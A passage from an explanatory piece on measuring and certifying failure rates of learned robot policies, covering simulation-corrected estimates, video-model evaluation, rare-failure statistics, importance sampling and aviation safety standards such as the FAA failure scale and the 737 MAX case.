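Badithela and colleagues tested the method with an arm that moved about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, rebuilt the table and background in a simulator, and added up to 2,100 other objects that existed only in simulation. They gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp and 1 for the complete task, so their averages are not strict success rates.

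The first policy had trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested whether it could handle other objects. In each experiment, they tested 60 objects both in simulation and physically, with five physical attempts per object, and another 700 objects only in simulation. For the 60 objects, the average score was 0.25 in physical trials and 0.19 in simulation, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.7. The 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide with physical trials alone and 0.16 wide with SureSim. Physical trials alone would have needed about 80 objects to get the narrower interval, so the simulator saved over 25% of the trials, or about 100 attempts. To use the simulator, the researchers had to model the objects, scan the background and tune the lighting. That work would be worthwhile if they tested many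 policies in the same set-up, but probably not for a single test.

They also tested π0, fine-tuned on seven objects, with each object starting at one of four positions. The correlation was 0.59, and SureSim saved over 20% of the physical trials. With only three of the positions, the correlation dropped to −0.05 and the simulator didn't help. Its average of 0.93 was fairly close to the real 0.98, but it didn't predict which objects the robot would have trouble with. The variance of *Y* − *f* was 0.029, twice the variance of the real scores. This is discouraging for evaluating very reliable robots, since they produce few failures for a simulator to predict.

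Getting simulated results to correlate well with real ones takes effort even at moderate failure rates. A real robot can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same position, so one simulated attempt is a poor match for one real attempt. Badithela and colleagues therefore averaged 20 simulated attempts from within a two-centimetre square around each real starting position, and used the same random seeds in simulation and reality. They expect little correlation between single pass-or-fail attempts when the policy chooses its movements partly at random.

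An older method, control variates, weights the simulated scores by how well they correlate with the real ones. Badithela and colleagues compared it with SureSim by treating one simulator as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulator. The two simulators' scores had a correlation of 0.97, and both methods gave narrower 90% confidence intervals than the "real" trials alone. But as simulations were added, the control variate intervals could miss the true average more often than the stated confidence level allows. SureSim's intervals contain the true average at least as often as stated for any number of trials, if all the scenes come from the same distribution.

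The SureSim experiments did not quite meet that condition, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the paired ones. In simulation, π0 scored 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. The difference could be chance, but if the extra objects are harder, SureSim's estimate for the original collection would be about five points too low.

### Bounds that allow for a gap

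Another approach is to widen the bound on the failure rate enough to cover the simulator's error. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, start by assuming that the simulator represents reality exactly and that simulated trials are independent draws from the same distribution. They then calculate an upper confidence bound from the number of simulated failures, in the same way as the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval. In tests on simulated robots such as a four-legged walker, the bounds held at least as often as the confidence level required. However, these tests took place entirely in simulation, so the first assumption was true by construction.

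In the earlier example, the policy failed 160 of 2,000 simulated trials, which gives an upper bound of 9.1% at 95% confidence. The paired scenes suggest that the real failure rate is about 16%. The bound is calculated correctly, but applying it to real trials wrongly assumes that the policy fails as often in reality as in simulation.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager acknowledge that no simulator meets the assumption exactly. They also derive wider bounds that keep their stated confidence as long as the gap between simulation and reality is no larger than an amount the user chooses. The simplest bound of this kind, for a pass-or-fail task, assumes that the real failure rate is at most ε higher than the simulated one:

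real failure rate ≤ upper bound in simulation + ε

The bound in the example becomes 14.1% with ε = 5 points, which is probably still too low, and 19.1% with ε = 10 points, which is probably high enough. The 2,000 simulated trials don't show which ε is right, so someone has to measure the gap with physical trials.

The estimated gap from the 100 paired scenes is 8 points, and at most about 13.5 points at 95% confidence. Adding this upper limit to 9.1% gives a bound of about 23%, with at least 90% confidence that both parts hold. The 100 physical trials alone give about the same bound at 90% confidence, so the 2,000 simulations add almost nothing. With an allowance of ε for the gap, no amount of simulation can show that the real failure rate is below ε.

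### Generated video as a simulator

A conventional simulator requires a model of every object and a good approximation of its physics, which is especially hard to build for cloth, liquids and people. A video model can instead generate what the robot's cameras would see. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, on a large set of robot recordings. The resulting model takes the current images from four cameras and the robot's next movements, and generates the next images. The policy chooses further movements from those images, and this continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and scores it as a success or failure.

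The team compared the videos with over 1,600 physical trials of a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of one VLA in familiar conditions, on five tasks with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved in the real trials.

For unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image editor to alter the view from the overhead camera, and a second version of Veo generated matching views for the other three cameras. The changes were a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy nearby, a large soft toy nearby, and a new object for the robot to handle. The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and the new objects most. The MMRV between predicted and real success rates was 0.06,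 and the Pearson correlation was 0.86. The predicted rates were again too low.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only four kinds of change. If the two quantities were unrelated, four points would still give a correlation of at least 0.86 in either direction about one time in seven. The policies were also harder to tell apart on the new objects, because they all did badly.

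The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead. To look for dangerous behaviour without the risk of physical tests, the team also generated scenes that contained a hazard. In one video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The robot did both again when the team staged the scenes with real props. Developers can try to fix problems like these, but a handful of examples doesn't show how often a robot would hurt someone.

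Some errors occur only in generated video. In one DeepMind example, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Yu and colleagues point out that many such models predict well from real images but get much worse when they must continue from their own output, and eight seconds is too short to test most household tasks. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, calls it outcome preservation when a generated trial ends as the real one would have. If a video shows a success where the real robot would have dropped the mug, the policy looks better than it is. On average, the DeepMind videos made policies look worse than they were, but this could differ for other tasks. The team already had paired trials, so they could have corrected the average as SureSim does.

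### Predicting failures from edited images

It may be possible to predict some failures without simulating any movement. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, developed a method called RoboART for this. Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's weaknesses. RoboART works as follows:

1. An image editor changes about 100 pictures of ordinary starting scenes, for example by making the light blue. A second model discards poor edits.
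2. The policy processes each edited picture, and RoboART measures how far the policy's internal representation of it is from those of the most similar training pictures.
3. RoboART sets a distance threshold using unedited pictures. If the policy fails 35% of the time in ordinary conditions, the threshold is set so that about 35% of ordinary pictures are beyond it.
4. The predicted failure rate under the change is the share of edited pictures beyond the threshold.

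Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies for grasping objects, each with a success rate of about 65% in ordinary conditions. They ran at least 20 physical trials per policy under each of twelve changes to the scene, for more than 500 trials in total. The rank correlation between RoboART's predicted success rates and the real ones was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the height of the table would reduce one policy's success rate much more than having a person stand nearby. In the real trials, the new table height reduced that policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, and the person made little difference.

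Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. This is plausible for the first policy, because even a perfect prediction would differ from a 20-trial result by about 9 points on average if the true rate were 50%. For the second policy, much of the 19-point error probably comes from the prediction rather than from noise in the trials.

The predictions were still useful for choosing what data to collect. The team recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART predicted would be worst for the first policy. Training the policy further on these demonstrations raised its success rates in those conditions to between two and seven times their earlier values. Its success rates also improved with other light and table colours, for which the team had collected no data.

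RoboART's third step is a weakness in its estimates of failure rates. The threshold makes the share of unusual pictures equal to the failure rate in ordinary conditions, but those pictures aren't necessarily the ones where the robot fails. RoboART also can't detect changes that don't appear in a picture, such as a mug that looks the same but weighs more.

### Searching near the boundary

ROBOGATE concentrates its trials on conditions where the robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Kim used it to test a scripted controller, not a learned policy, on picking up and placing objects in simulation. The tests varied eight conditions, including the number of obstacles and the object's friction, mass, size and shape.

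In the first stage, Kim spread 10,000 trials of one arm evenly over the ranges of these conditions. In the second, Kim ran another 10,000 in the ranges where the arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, with extra trials for slippery, heavy objects. A statistical model fitted to all 20,000 results separated successes from failures slightly better than one fitted to the first 10,000, scoring 0.780 compared with 0.754 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

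Kim also fitted a formula for the friction coefficient at which the arm succeeds half the time, given the object's mass *m* in kilograms:

(1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

This gives about 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the second, which doesn't match the formula.) An engineer could use such a boundary to decide which objects to let the robot handle, after checking it on a real arm.

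The arm failed in 67% of trials in the first stage, 36% in the second and 51% overall. Kim used the same controller in both stages, and the failure rate changed because he chose different conditions. The search lowered the rate here because the arm almost always failed in so many of the original conditions. With a robot that usually succeeds, the same search would raise the rate, since the boundary would be among the hardest conditions. Even the 67% from the first stage would match a warehouse's failure rate only if the warehouse received very slippery and very rough objects in the same proportions.

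Suppose a search runs 1,000 trials with wet glass mugs and finds 300 failures. At that rate, wet glass mugs would add 0.06 percentage points to the robot's overall failure rate in a café where they make up one in 500 mugs, and 3 points where they make up one in ten. The search shows developers a weakness to fix, but estimating a failure rate from it requires knowing how often each condition occurs in use and how often the search tried it. Developers can then reweight the results, as importance sampling does, but reweighting can't recover conditions that the search never tried.

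### New conditions need new pairs

Prediction-powered inference also depends on which conditions the experimenter chose. If the paired scenes come from *Q* but the robot will work in *Q*′, the pairs estimate the simulator's average error over *Q*, not the average over *Q*′ that the owner needs. More simulated scenes from *Q*′ don't help, because they don't measure the simulator's errors there.

Suppose a simulator's success rate is 4 points too high for white mugs and 30 points too high for glass ones, because it renders glass badly. An experimenter who compares simulated and real trials only on white mugs will subtract 4 points. In a café where half the mugs are white and half are glass, the simulator's success rate is 17 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is still 13 points too high. The estimate's confidence interval could be very narrow and still exclude the true rate.

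In Badithela and colleagues' results, the simulator's error depended on the starting position. Across all four positions, π0's average score was 0.825 in reality and 0.820 in simulation. Across only the first three, it was 0.983 in reality and 0.932 in simulation, so the simulator was about 5 points too pessimistic. This implies that it was about 13 points too optimistic at the fourth position, and that the errors nearly cancelled in the overall average. If someone had paired real and simulated trials at only the first three positions and then used the robot at the fourth, the correction would have raised an estimate that was already too high.

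The gap also depends on the policy, so a new version of the software needs its own paired trials. A user who expects several conditions can run paired trials in each, correct each simulated rate separately, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. This requires physical trials in every condition, including rare ones, and the user has to know about them in advance.

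## Why rare failures are hard to certify

If the mug-shelving arm shelves 59 randomly chosen mugs in a row, its owner can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million attempts, the owner would need about three million successes in a row.

Both numbers come from one short calculation. A robot with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out that failure rate at 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

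(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 5%, the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the tester needs about 3/*p* trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse: after *n* trials without a failure, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. (This is the top of a Clopper-Pearson interval with the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end, since nobody minds if the robot is more reliable than claimed.)

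| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Time for one robot at 90 seconds a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 7.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 month |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 8.5 years |

A hundred robots running day and night could finish the last test in a month, but someone would have to set up three million scenes, each a new draw from the deployment distribution.

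A robot must also fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that fails 2% of the time is well within a 5% limit, yet it gets through 59 trials without a failure only 30% of the time. To pass four times out of five, a robot would need a failure rate below about 0.4%.

### What one failure costs

Suppose the arm drops a mug on its 40th trial. It can still meet the 5% limit at 95% confidence, but it now needs 93 trials in total, with no further failures. For a limit of one in a million, a single failure raises the requirement from about 3 million trials to 4.7 million, or from 8.5 years of testing to 13.5.

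*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings the buyer can't see, and shows how the number of trials required grows with each failure. Its numbers are for a 5% limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence, so the first row has 45 trials instead of 59.

| Failures observed | Trials needed | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
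| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The closer a robot's true failure rate is to the limit, the more trials it takes to show that the rate is below the limit. From the row for 20 failures to the row for 100, the gap between the measured rate and the limit roughly halves, from 1.3 to 0.6 percentage points, and the number of trials roughly quadruples.

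In one test, a policy for a simulated car failed 4.6% of 10,000 trials. The upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, just over the 5% limit, so the policy did not pass. The researchers were certifying each policy under nine levels of noise at once, and they used a stricter bound for each level to keep the overall risk of error at 10%. If they had tested only that one level, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

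A tester who restarts the count after each failure, perhaps after a small change to the policy, can eventually get a failure-free run by chance. If the change does nothing and the true failure rate is 5%, each new run of 59 trials has about a 5% chance of having no failures. Over 20 runs, the chance of at least one failure-free run is 63%. A failure-free run is therefore good evidence only if the tester also reports the earlier runs.

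### The classic arguments that testing cannot be enough

Engineers met this problem long before learned robot policies, in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no statistical method can show that such software is reliable enough. Their argument has six steps:

1. A failure could kill people, so its probability must be extremely low, usually between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.
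2. Software doesn't wear out, but it receives varied inputs, and some of them trigger design faults. If each input causes a failure with probability *p*, and *K* inputs arrive every hour, the probability of a failure within *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), or about 1 − e^(−*Ktp*).
3. Testers who can't rely on the program's internal structure have to learn its failure rate from how often it fails. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, the first failure takes 10¹⁰ hours on average, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, it takes 114 years.
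4. Extrapolating from the faults that engineers have already found and fixed doesn't shorten the test enough.
5. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the software receives inputs rarely and testers can check each answer quickly. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second.
6. Combining several separately written programs helps only if they fail independently, and testers can't confirm this by experiment at such low failure rates.

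They illustrate the fourth step with a program that failed on 98% of inputs after engineers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for flight once 23 bugs were removed. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Suppose two policies each propose a dangerous movement once in 10,000 attempts, and the robot moves dangerously only if both are wrong at once. If they fail independently, this happens once in 100 million attempts. But two policies that learned from the same demonstrations may well misjudge the same glass mug. If both are wrong together once in 100,000 attempts, the robot moves dangerously 1,000 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

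Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from a different premise, that some faults cause failures much more often than others. Testers usually find the frequent ones first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

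They argue that a better statistical model can't solve this because a few failures contain so little information. Combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps but not enough. They still defend very strict targets. One failure per billion hours means about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, which doesn't seem unreasonable to ask of a critical system. A system might meet that target even if no one could show that it did.

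Both arguments depend on how low the failure rate has to be. Engineers can still test whether a robot fails less than 5% of the time, which takes 59 successes. For a robot that makes one attempt every 90 seconds, a limit of one harmful failure in a million attempts equals one in 25,000 hours. This is 40,000 times less strict than one in a billion hours, but testing it with a single robot still takes years. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

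The same arithmetic applies to cars. In 2016, the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so at 95% confidence the answer is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 95% chance of failing this test, because it would have at least one death over that distance. Less serious crashes are much more common, so comparing crash rates takes fewer miles.

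### Adding what the tester already knows

The rule of three uses only the trial results. A tester may have other good reasons to expect the robot to be reliable, such as a simple design or a long record with an earlier version. A Bayesian prior can include this evidence, but nobody knows exactly which distribution to use.

Researchers at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid choosing a complete prior. In a simple version, the tester makes only one prior claim, for example "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000". The method then uses the prior distribution that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit this claim.

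Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let *L* be the limit that the robot has to meet, with *L* above ε. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above *L*, where a bad robot is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the robot meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *L*)ⁿ]

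Suppose the failure rate must not exceed 0.1%. A tester who starts out 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.01% needs 830 failure-free trials to become 95% confident that the robot meets the limit, compared with 2,995 from the trials alone. A tester who starts out only 50% confident needs 3,270, so weak prior evidence doesn't save any trials. For a limit of one in a million, starting out 90% confident that the rate is at most one in ten million reduces the requirement from 3 million trials to about 830,000, which would still take one robot 2.4 years.

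Only the prior claim justifies running fewer trials, so that claim needs its own evidence. A robot that fails 0.2% of the time, twice the limit, has a 19% chance of passing the 830-trial test but only a 0.25% chance of passing the 2,995-trial test.

For conventional software, the evidence might come from a mathematical proof or a careful inspection of the code, but neither is readily available for a learned policy with billions of weights. A prior claim about harm may be easier to justify than one about task failure, for instance if the gripper is too weak to injure a hand. The method also assumes that the trials and the prior claim both concern the conditions in which the robot will work.

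### Testing likely failures more often

In importance sampling, testers focus on conditions where failure is likely, then weight each result to correct for how often they chose that condition.

Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability of condition *x* in deployment and *S*(*x*) its probability in the test. The weight is

*W*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)

If *y*ᵢ is 1 when trial *i* fails and 0 when it succeeds, the estimated failure rate is

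(1/*n*) Σ *W*(*x*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ

A condition that appears ten times as often in the test as in deployment gets a weight of one-tenth, so on average the estimate equals the failure rate in deployment. This holds only if every condition in which the robot can fail has some chance of appearing in the test.

Suppose wet glass mugs make up 1% of the mugs in a café. The arm fails on 5% of them and almost never on anything else, so its overall failure rate is about 0.05%. In 1,000 ordinary trials, it would have a 61% chance of never failing. A tester who suspects that wet glass is a problem can instead use wet glass mugs in 500 of the 1,000 trials. Each wet glass mug then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other mug 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the arm fails on 25 wet glass mugs and no others, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.05%.

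The estimate is correct and is based on 25 failures instead of none or one, but it isn't enough to certify a failure rate close to 0.05%. The arm handled only 500 ordinary mugs, and by the rule of three it could still fail on up to 0.6% of them. Since ordinary mugs make up 99% of the café's mugs, the overall failure rate could also be around 0.6%. To show that the rate is much lower, a tester needs either more trials with ordinary mugs or a good independent reason to believe that they are safe.

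### A learned guide to failures

In a real scene, many details vary at once, and the tester may not know which ones matter. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, called a criticality model, on the outcomes of earlier trials to predict which conditions lead to failure. They used its scores to choose which conditions to test more often, both to collect training data and to estimate the failure rate.

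One of their robots was a simulated four-legged walker crossing uneven ground. The criticality model chose among 10,000 combinations of the position, width and height of a bump or hollow. A trial failed if the robot fell, hit something hard with its body or thigh, got stuck or ran out of time. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 3.58 in 10,000, so ordinary testing would have produced about one failure in every 2,800 trials.

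He and colleagues ran about 120,000 importance-sampled trials, in which the original policy failed at least 681 times. That is far more than the about 43 failures expected from the same number of ordinary trials at the estimated rate of 3.58 per 10,000. This rate applies to a simulator and a range of terrain that the researchers chose, not to the ground a real robot would meet.

They also tested a physical arm that had to put a banana on a plate. Over 50 importance-sampled trials, the original policy had an estimated failure rate of 11.2%, with a 95% interval of 6.2% to 16.7%. A common check on such an estimate is the effective sample size, (Σ*W*)²/Σ*W*², where *W* is a trial's importance weight. It equals the number of trials when all the weights are equal and shrinks as they become less equal. Here it was only 12.4, so a few trials influenced the estimate much more than the rest.

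The interval may therefore be too narrow. He and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling the same 50 trials, which can't show how much the estimate would have changed if the robot had failed in a heavily weighted scene where it happened to succeed. When they collected training data for this task, they drew a tenth of the scenes without regard to risk, which limits each scene's weight to 10. If the test used the same mixture, one failure in a scene with the maximum weight would have added 10/50, or 20 percentage points, to the estimate.

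### Missed failures and extreme weights

Suppose one mug in 1,000 has a cracked handle and the arm drops every cracked mug, which adds 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate. The criticality model's training data included no cracked handles, and it gives these mugs a negligible score. If the tester chooses mugs only by the model's scores, no cracked mug appears in the test. Running more trials narrows the confidence interval, but the estimate stays 0.1 percentage points too low.

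Testers can protect themselves by drawing some conditions from the ordinary distribution. If they draw a tenth of 1,000 trials this way, each trial has about a one in 10,000 chance of including a cracked mug, which gets a weight of 10. About 90% of such tests still contain no cracked mugs, so their estimates are 0.1 percentage points too low. In most of the others, a single cracked mug adds one percentage point, ten times the correct amount. These errors average out over many tests, but most testers run only one.

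When the conditions change at every step of a trial, as they did for the four-legged robot, the weights multiply. If the conditions at each of ten steps are twice as likely in the test as in deployment, the weight of the whole trial is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. He et al. therefore stop favouring risky terrain when the product gets too small.

The usual confidence bounds also don't apply when the weights are unequal, because a weighted failure can add more or less than 1 to the total. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives a valid bound from the weighted average, its variance and the largest possible weight. In a simulated test of automatic braking, this bound approached the true failure rate faster than the usual bound as the number of trials grew.

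Their bound is much weaker when no failures occur, though. If half the conditions come from the ordinary distribution, no weight can be above 2. After *n* trials without a failure, their 95% bound is then about 17/*n*, compared with 3/*n* for ordinary trials. Importance sampling is therefore most useful for measuring how often a known weakness causes failures, and much less useful for showing that a robot has no serious weaknesses.

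### Evidence after a model update

Retraining a policy also limits the value of earlier trials, however many there were. If a maker runs 2,995 failure-free trials and then retrains the policy to handle a new kind of mug, those trials are no longer direct evidence about the robot customers will use, because retraining can change the policy's movements in every scene.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small software repair can introduce a new fault, which could increase the failure rate by any amount. They think engineers can become confident in a repair only by running the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

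An update can cause many new failures even when it lowers the estimated failure rate. In matched trials, He and colleagues compared the original policy for the four-legged robot with the final updated system. The update turned 681 failures into successes and 335 successes into failures, or about one new failure for every two it fixed. These counts come from trials that favoured risky terrain, so they aren't rates for ordinary terrain. The estimated failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000.

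A tester could try to reuse the old evidence by measuring only the new failures. Let *r* be the probability that the new policy fails in a scene where the old one would have succeeded. Then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + *r*

But showing that *r* is below 0.1% takes 2,995 paired trials without a new failure, as many as testing the new policy from scratch. The old trials save work only if the tester has another reason to believe that *r* is small. Conservative Bayesian inference can include that belief as prior evidence, but the tester still has to justify it.

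Another option is to keep the old policy and use the new one only in certain scenes. He et al. tested this in simulation with two-armed robots. Their system gave the new policy 124 of 1,000 scenes, in which the new policy avoided 19 of the old policy's failures and caused 8 new ones. The old policy still ran in the other 876, so earlier evidence about it remained relevant there. When the new policy handled every scene, it failed in 16.3% of trials, compared with 14.4% for the old policy.

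Frequent updates limit how much evidence a maker can collect for any one version. If the maker updates the policy every 30 days, a single robot can complete at most 28,800 trials of 90 seconds on each version. Even if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 9,600. With 100 robots, the bound could be close to one in a million by the end of the 30 days, but the next update would then make the evidence partly out of date.

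### When deployment changes the conditions

A certified failure rate applies only to the tested conditions, even if the policy stays the same. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, nobody could predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

In *CORE-RL*, a policy for a simulated robot that had to reach a goal safely failed in 2.9% of 10,000 trials. The upper bound on its failure rate was 3.3%, which met the 5% limit. When GS and colleagues added random noise to the robot's sensor readings, scaled to 5% of their range, the policy failed in 39% of trials. The first bound was still correct for noise-free sensors, but it would have badly misled a buyer whose sensors were slightly noisy.

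Deploying a robot can also change its operating conditions. A café owner who sees the arm shelve hundreds of mugs correctly may start giving it wine glasses, and the staff may start reaching past it while it moves. Such changes are more likely the better the robot performs at first.

Very low failure rates are especially sensitive to changes in operating conditions. Suppose a tester has shown that a robot fails in at most 0.1% of attempts under the tested conditions. If one attempt in 1,000 now takes place under an untested condition, the robot might fail in all of those attempts, so the upper bound doubles to about 0.2%. If one attempt in 100 takes place under that condition, the bound rises to about 1.1%.

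## How other safety-critical fields set acceptable risk

Most safety-critical fields limit each kind of failure according to how much harm it could do, rather than setting one permitted failure rate for the whole machine. On an airliner, there is no limit on how often an entertainment screen can break, but a failure that would destroy the aircraft is permitted only about once in a billion flight hours.

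### Aircraft systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out this scale for airliners in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. The circular describes one accepted way to comply with the regulation on aircraft systems, and manufacturers may propose others. The scale applies to failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, such as losing all the cockpit displays, regardless of which faults cause it. The unit of exposure is an average flight hour.

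| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

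The limits are order-of-magnitude values. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the stated limit.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. They concluded that system failures should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

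10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a total probability of catastrophic failure of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

A manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This usually requires redundancy, which helps much less if the duplicated parts can fail together. Suppose each of two flight computers gives a dangerously wrong command with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour. If 1% of these failures affect both computers, perhaps through a shared power supply, the probability that both fail together is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁹. Manufacturers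 therefore have to search for common causes of failure as well as calculate failure rates.

A backup that has already failed without anyone noticing gives no protection either. In one of the FAA's examples, the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of being in this state. The part it backs up must then fail no more than once in a million hours to keep the combined failure rate at or below one in a billion hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹).

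Engineers calculate these probabilities from component failure rates and fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of faults that lead to a failure condition. Demonstrating the probabilities by flying would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers use ground, flight or simulator tests where necessary to confirm a failure's effects.

The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because engineers can't determine every state the system could be in. It accepts development assurance instead, which is a controlled process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The process must be more rigorous when a failure could be more severe. The process reduces design errors but doesn't measure how often the software fails. It is also poorly suited to learned policies, because nobody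 can trace a written requirement to the weights that are supposed to fulfil it.

The FAA says that even a correctly calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ doesn't show compliance if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

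The rule against catastrophic single failures should have excluded this design, but Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, so the rule didn't apply. Boeing chose this classification because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it with a procedure they already knew.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the nose-down movement in a simulator, but it had not simulated the sensor fault that caused it. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off several alerts, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

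More precise data on the sensor would not have corrected the mistake. A failure rate of one in 100,000 flight hours would meet the limit for a major condition, but it is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed.

Congress reformed aircraft certification in 2020, and the 2024 circular follows its instruction to document how quickly pilots must respond to failures. If a safety assessment depends on the crew, the manufacturer should now verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it and that they can act in time. It should also consider what happens if they don't. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so this part of the assessment relies on expert judgement. A robot maker who counts on a supervisor to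 press the stop button similarly assumes that the supervisor will notice the problem and act in time.

### Safety functions in machines

In factories, the usual limits apply to safety functions such as a protective stop. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, counts dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to act when needed. Halting the arm for no reason is a nuisance but not a dangerous failure.

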